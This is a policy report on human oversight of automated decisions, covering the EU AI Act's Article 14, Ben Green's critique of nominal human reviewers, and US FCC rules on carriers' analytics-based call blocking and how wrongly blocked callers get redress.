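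Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private lender that adopts a new scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. The GDPR applies in the meantime, so customers like CK can still demand an explanation.

One duty on training is already in force, but the Omnibus weakened it. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

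The Commission's draft guidelines cover which systems count as high-risk. The consultation ran until June 23, 2026, and the guidelines will not be binding even when final, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains. The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply the requirements, including Articles 14 and 26. Spain's national AI supervisor, AESIA, has already written a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

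### Can required oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies adopt flawed systems they could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the employee at the end of the process rather than on those who built or bought the system.

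Few governments would openly defend letting a benefits system decide alone if it wrongly refused 20% of eligible applicants. Adding a reviewer who catches one in ten of its mistakes would only lower that to 18%, but it would greatly improve the system's reputation, because the agency could then claim that a person makes every decision.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The public would also have a chance to review and approve the proposal.

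The best reply is that the AI Act does not accept human oversight as a substitute for a sound system. Under Article 14, oversight addresses the risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Adding a reviewer doesn't remove the high-risk label, so the developer gains nothing by it. Reviewers can also catch errors that no test before launch would find. A system may be accurate for nearly everyone and still have the wrong record for one customer, who may have to go to court if no employee reviews the decision. An employee who sees two contradictory scores doesn't need to be good at credit assessment to notice that something is wrong.

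The reply works less well for the GDPR, where human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. This creates the incentive Green warns about, to appoint a nominal reviewer. The SCHUFA judgment limits this tactic, but only when somebody can prove how closely staff follow the score. The AI Act also has a gap, because it requires that reviewers be able to override a system but doesn't require evidence that they do so when they should. Green's demand for such evidence is compatible with keeping the reviewers, and the Commission could adopt part of it by using its guidelines on Article 14 to recommend testing reviewers with planted errors.

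## Call blocking by telephone companies

American phone companies use software to stop scam calls before the phone rings, and nobody reviews individual calls. Checking a million suspicious calls a day at 30 seconds each would take more than 1,000 people on eight-hour shifts, and every caller would have to wait for a decision. People review call patterns before blocking starts and callers' complaints afterwards.

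The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rules for call blocking. One of its orders, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), cites reported phone fraud losses of $850 million a year, with a median loss of $1,480. But blocking the wrong call can stop a patient from hearing about a test result, and phone companies (*carriers*) generally have a duty to complete every call. The rules make exceptions to that duty and protect carriers from liability if they meet certain conditions.

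### What the software looks for

The carrier of the person receiving the call usually decides whether to block it, often with the help of a specialist analytics firm. In the Federal Register (2019), the FCC gave examples of useful signals, including large bursts of calls, very short calls, a low share of calls that connect, numbers dialled in sequence and many complaints about the same line. None of these proves fraud, since a school announcing a snow day also makes hundreds of short calls at once.

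The software must also consider caller-ID authentication where it is available. Scammers often *spoof* a number, which means making a false one appear on the recipient's screen. To make this harder, the carrier that puts a call onto the network attaches an encrypted statement of how much it knows about the caller. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) describes three levels:

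- **A:** the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B:** the carrier knows its customer but has not verified the number.
- **C:** the call came from elsewhere, for example from abroad, and the carrier has no relationship with whoever made it.

An A attestation is evidence that the number is genuine, but the caller may still be dishonest. If the carrier's direct customer is a reseller, the attestation may also give little information about who is really calling. Many calls arrive with no attestation because the system works only on internet-based networks.

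Suppose the software combines all this into a risk score from 0 to 100. A carrier could connect calls below 60 as usual, add a label such as "Scam likely" to those between 60 and 89, and block the rest. (The numbers are invented.) The person receiving a labeled call acts as the reviewer, since they see the recommendation and decide whether to answer, but they have no such choice when the carrier blocks the call. Wrong labels do less harm than wrong blocks, so it makes sense to set a lower score for labeling than for blocking.

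However, a lawful caller may find it harder to discover a wrong label than a wrong block. Carriers must notify callers of blocks based on analytics, but a labelled call just goes unanswered. The FCC has also declined to require a complaints process for labels. Carriers offer one voluntarily under *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2026), which the industry association USTelecom adopted in April.

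### Two kinds of permission

The current rule, 47 CFR 64.1200(k), protects two kinds of blocking based on analytics. The FCC (2020) introduced the first kind, which customers can turn off, and added the second later that year. The table is based on the text in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| | Customers can opt out | Customers can't opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it covers | Unwanted calls | Calls in a pattern that is "highly likely to be illegal" |
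| Human oversight | Not mentioned | Required, together with network monitoring |
| Check before blocking | The analytics must be reasonable | The carrier must also have a process for judging the particular pattern |
| Information for customers | Enough to make an informed choice | That the carrier does this kind of blocking |

In both cases, the carrier must treat callers neutrally, charge customers nothing extra and handle complaints from blocked callers free of charge.

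Customers can opt out of some call blocking, which partly replaces human oversight, but they can't easily judge a service if they never hear about its mistakes. They can ask for a list of the calls that the service blocked in the previous 28 days, which the carrier must supply within three business days. The carrier doesn't have to list calls that it blocked without offering an opt-out.

A carrier may not use these permissions to block a call to 911, and it must make "all reasonable efforts" not to block calls from 911 centres and government emergency numbers. These protections don't cover a clinic phoning a patient with an urgent result.

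### Reviewing a pattern

Before a carrier blocks a pattern of calls without letting customers opt out, it must reasonably determine that the calls are highly likely to be illegal. The FCC does not prescribe the steps, but in the Federal Register's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2021), it suggests dialling the number, reading complaints about it or contacting the carrier that originated the calls. It expects carriers to need more than one of these. For example, an emergency-alert line may not accept incoming calls, so dialling it would prove little.

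A person who reviews a pattern of calls can do far more good or harm than one who reviews a single call. Suppose a pattern contains 100,000 calls, of which 98% are scams and 2% are appointment reminders. An employee who investigates 20 of the calls at random has about a two-thirds chance of finding only scams. Approving the block would then stop 2,000 lawful calls. The employee would need to check about 150 calls to have a 95% chance of finding at least one reminder.

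The reminders probably come from just a few sources, so examining each number or originating carrier in the pattern separately would help. The carrier could then exempt those sources and block the rest.

The rule doesn't require a person to approve every pattern, and it doesn't specify how long a review should take. Carriers must be able to show the FCC that they followed an appropriate process, but this doesn't show that their staff catch the software's mistakes. The rules, orders and industry documents cited here include no controlled study of how well telecoms reviewers catch such mistakes, and no account of how engineers in network operations centres accept or reject changes that an AI proposes.

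### A clinic gets its number back

This example is hypothetical, but its steps follow the FCC's rules and industry practice. A clinic's phone system calls 600 patients in ten minutes to move their appointments. Most of the calls last under 20 seconds, and many go unanswered. One carrier's software wrongly flags the calls as a scam and starts blocking the clinic's number.

Cloud Communications' *The FCC requires blocking notification using SIP code 603* points out that a caller can't seek a correction without knowing about the block and who is responsible. Lack of this information used to be a serious obstacle. In 2023 TCN, which supplies call-centre software, told the FCC that diagnosing a single wrong block and reporting it to the right carrier took 10 to 20 hours.

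Since March 25, 2026, carriers that block a call based on analytics have had to respond with the code 603+, which includes the words "Network Blocked" and contact details for complaints. The version that TransNexus sells to carriers also includes an identifier for the call and a web address.

The notice may not reach the clinic in full. If the call passes through older equipment, the code can be replaced by a more general one that doesn't show the call was blocked. The clinic's phone system must also be able to read the message. The FCC expects most high-volume callers to update their systems, but a small clinic might notice only that its calls keep failing.

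Once the clinic knows which carrier to contact, it submits its name, the blocked number, the times of the calls and a statement that it has the right to use the number. It also explains why the block is wrong. The carrier or its analytics firm then considers the purpose of the calls, complaints from recipients and the main reasons for the block.

The clinic's explanation gives the reviewer information that the software lacked. But a scammer can also write a convincing explanation, so the reviewer should check it, perhaps by calling the clinic's published number or asking the clinic's own carrier.

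The FCC requires an update within 24 hours but sets no fixed deadline for a decision. Carriers that follow USTelecom's practices aim to decide within two business days, or one if the calls are critical to health or safety, such as urgent medical notices. Weekends don't count, so a clinic that complains on a Friday evening may have to wait until Monday even in an urgent case.

If the reviewer agrees with the clinic, the carrier must promptly stop blocking the number. The clinic still has to call the patients it could not reach. If other carriers also blocked the number, the clinic may need to complain to each of them. A carrier can block the number again if new evidence suggests that the calls are a nuisance or fraudulent.

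The process has some sensible protections against conflicts of interest. A carrier remains responsible for a mistake even if an outside firm did the analysis. Industry practices also discourage firms from using a complaint to sell other services, or from making callers register their numbers before they can complain. Callers may still register in advance, which could prevent some mistakes by giving the reviewer the relevant facts before a block begins.

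Participating companies promise to decide at least 95% of valid requests on time. This target measures only speed, so a company could meet it by rejecting every request on time.

### How often are the blocks wrong?

In September 2026, the FCC proposed a public scorecard for carriers in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026). One possible measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of legitimate calls that a carrier mistakenly blocks. The FCC gives no such rate for any carrier in the notice and asks where to find the best data on mistakenly blocked calls.

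Publishing this rate alongside the number of blocked calls is a good idea, since a carrier could otherwise improve its score by blocking more. But a carrier with a very low rate can still block many lawful calls. Suppose a carrier handles 900,000 lawful calls and 100,000 illegal ones, and blocks 900 of the lawful calls and 80,000 of the illegal ones. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, and about 1.1% of the calls it blocks are lawful. If the number of illegal calls falls to 10,000 and the software still blocks the same share of each type, the false positive rate stays the same, but about 10% of blocked calls are lawful.

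Complaints are a poor substitute for either figure because, like insurance appeals, they reveal only the mistakes that somebody challenges. A carrier could instead pick blocked calls at random and ask the originating carriers to identify the callers.

### How strict should blocking be?

Both carriers and callers can have mixed interests in call blocking. Banks, for instance, want carriers to stop criminals from impersonating them, but they also need their own fraud alerts to get through. In comments on the 2025 order, the American Bankers Association and its allies supported wider blocking of numbers that should never make calls. They also urged the FCC to require carriers to adopt the new notice within six months, but the FCC gave carriers a year because some needed more time to test their equipment.

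The two sides also argued about which code to use. The trade groups Cloud Communications Alliance and INCOMPAS preferred 608, which engineers had designed for blocking and some carriers already used. Large carriers preferred 603+ because it builds on a code already common in their networks. The bankers agreed with the carriers on this point. The FCC chose 603+ mainly because carriers were using 608 without identifying the company responsible or explaining how to complain.

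Carriers must block calls from numbers on a *do-not-originate list*. These are numbers that should never be used to make calls, and they can include invalid numbers, unassigned numbers and lines that only receive calls. Carriers don't have to predict anything about the caller to block these calls, so the argument is mostly about how long the list should be. Somos, a company that manages phone numbers, wanted a mandatory comprehensive list and said that about 70% of possible ten-digit numbers belong to no carrier. USTelecom replied that carriers already had to fix problems in some cases so that public safety calls got through. Some older equipment also can't handle long lists.

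The FCC let each carrier choose its own list of numbers to block, as long as it didn't leave out obvious ones that were easy to include. It also did not require carriers to block calls based on analytics. This distinction seems reasonable, because a carrier can check whether a number is in use, while a burst of short calls could come from a scammer or a clinic.

The FCC can also order carriers to refuse all traffic from another carrier that keeps letting illegal calls through. It must first send that carrier a notice with at least 14 days to comply, then an initial order with at least 14 more days to respond. The other carriers must cut it off within 30 days of a final order. A single caller has no such opportunity to object before being blocked. The difference is understandable, since cutting off a carrier also blocks calls from its lawful customers, but blocking a large pattern of calls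 can affect many lawful callers too.

In October 2025 the FCC proposed that carriers' blocking software should take into account whether a call came from outside the United States. This might catch more scams, but it could also make the software more likely to block calls from an American clinic that uses an overseas call centre and displays its own number. The proposal was not part of the rule as of June 2026.

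According to the FCC, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, said in 2024 guidance that carriers should block calls from abroad that display a British number, unless the caller is a British customer with the right to use that number. The carrier that brings the call into the country is responsible for checking this. One way to satisfy that carrier is to show evidence that the caller has been assigned the number, directly or indirectly.

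Disputes are therefore easier to settle under the British approach, because the reviewer can look at documents instead of judging whether a pattern of calls is probably illegal. But this check can't stop a scammer who calls from inside Britain or has the right to use the number.
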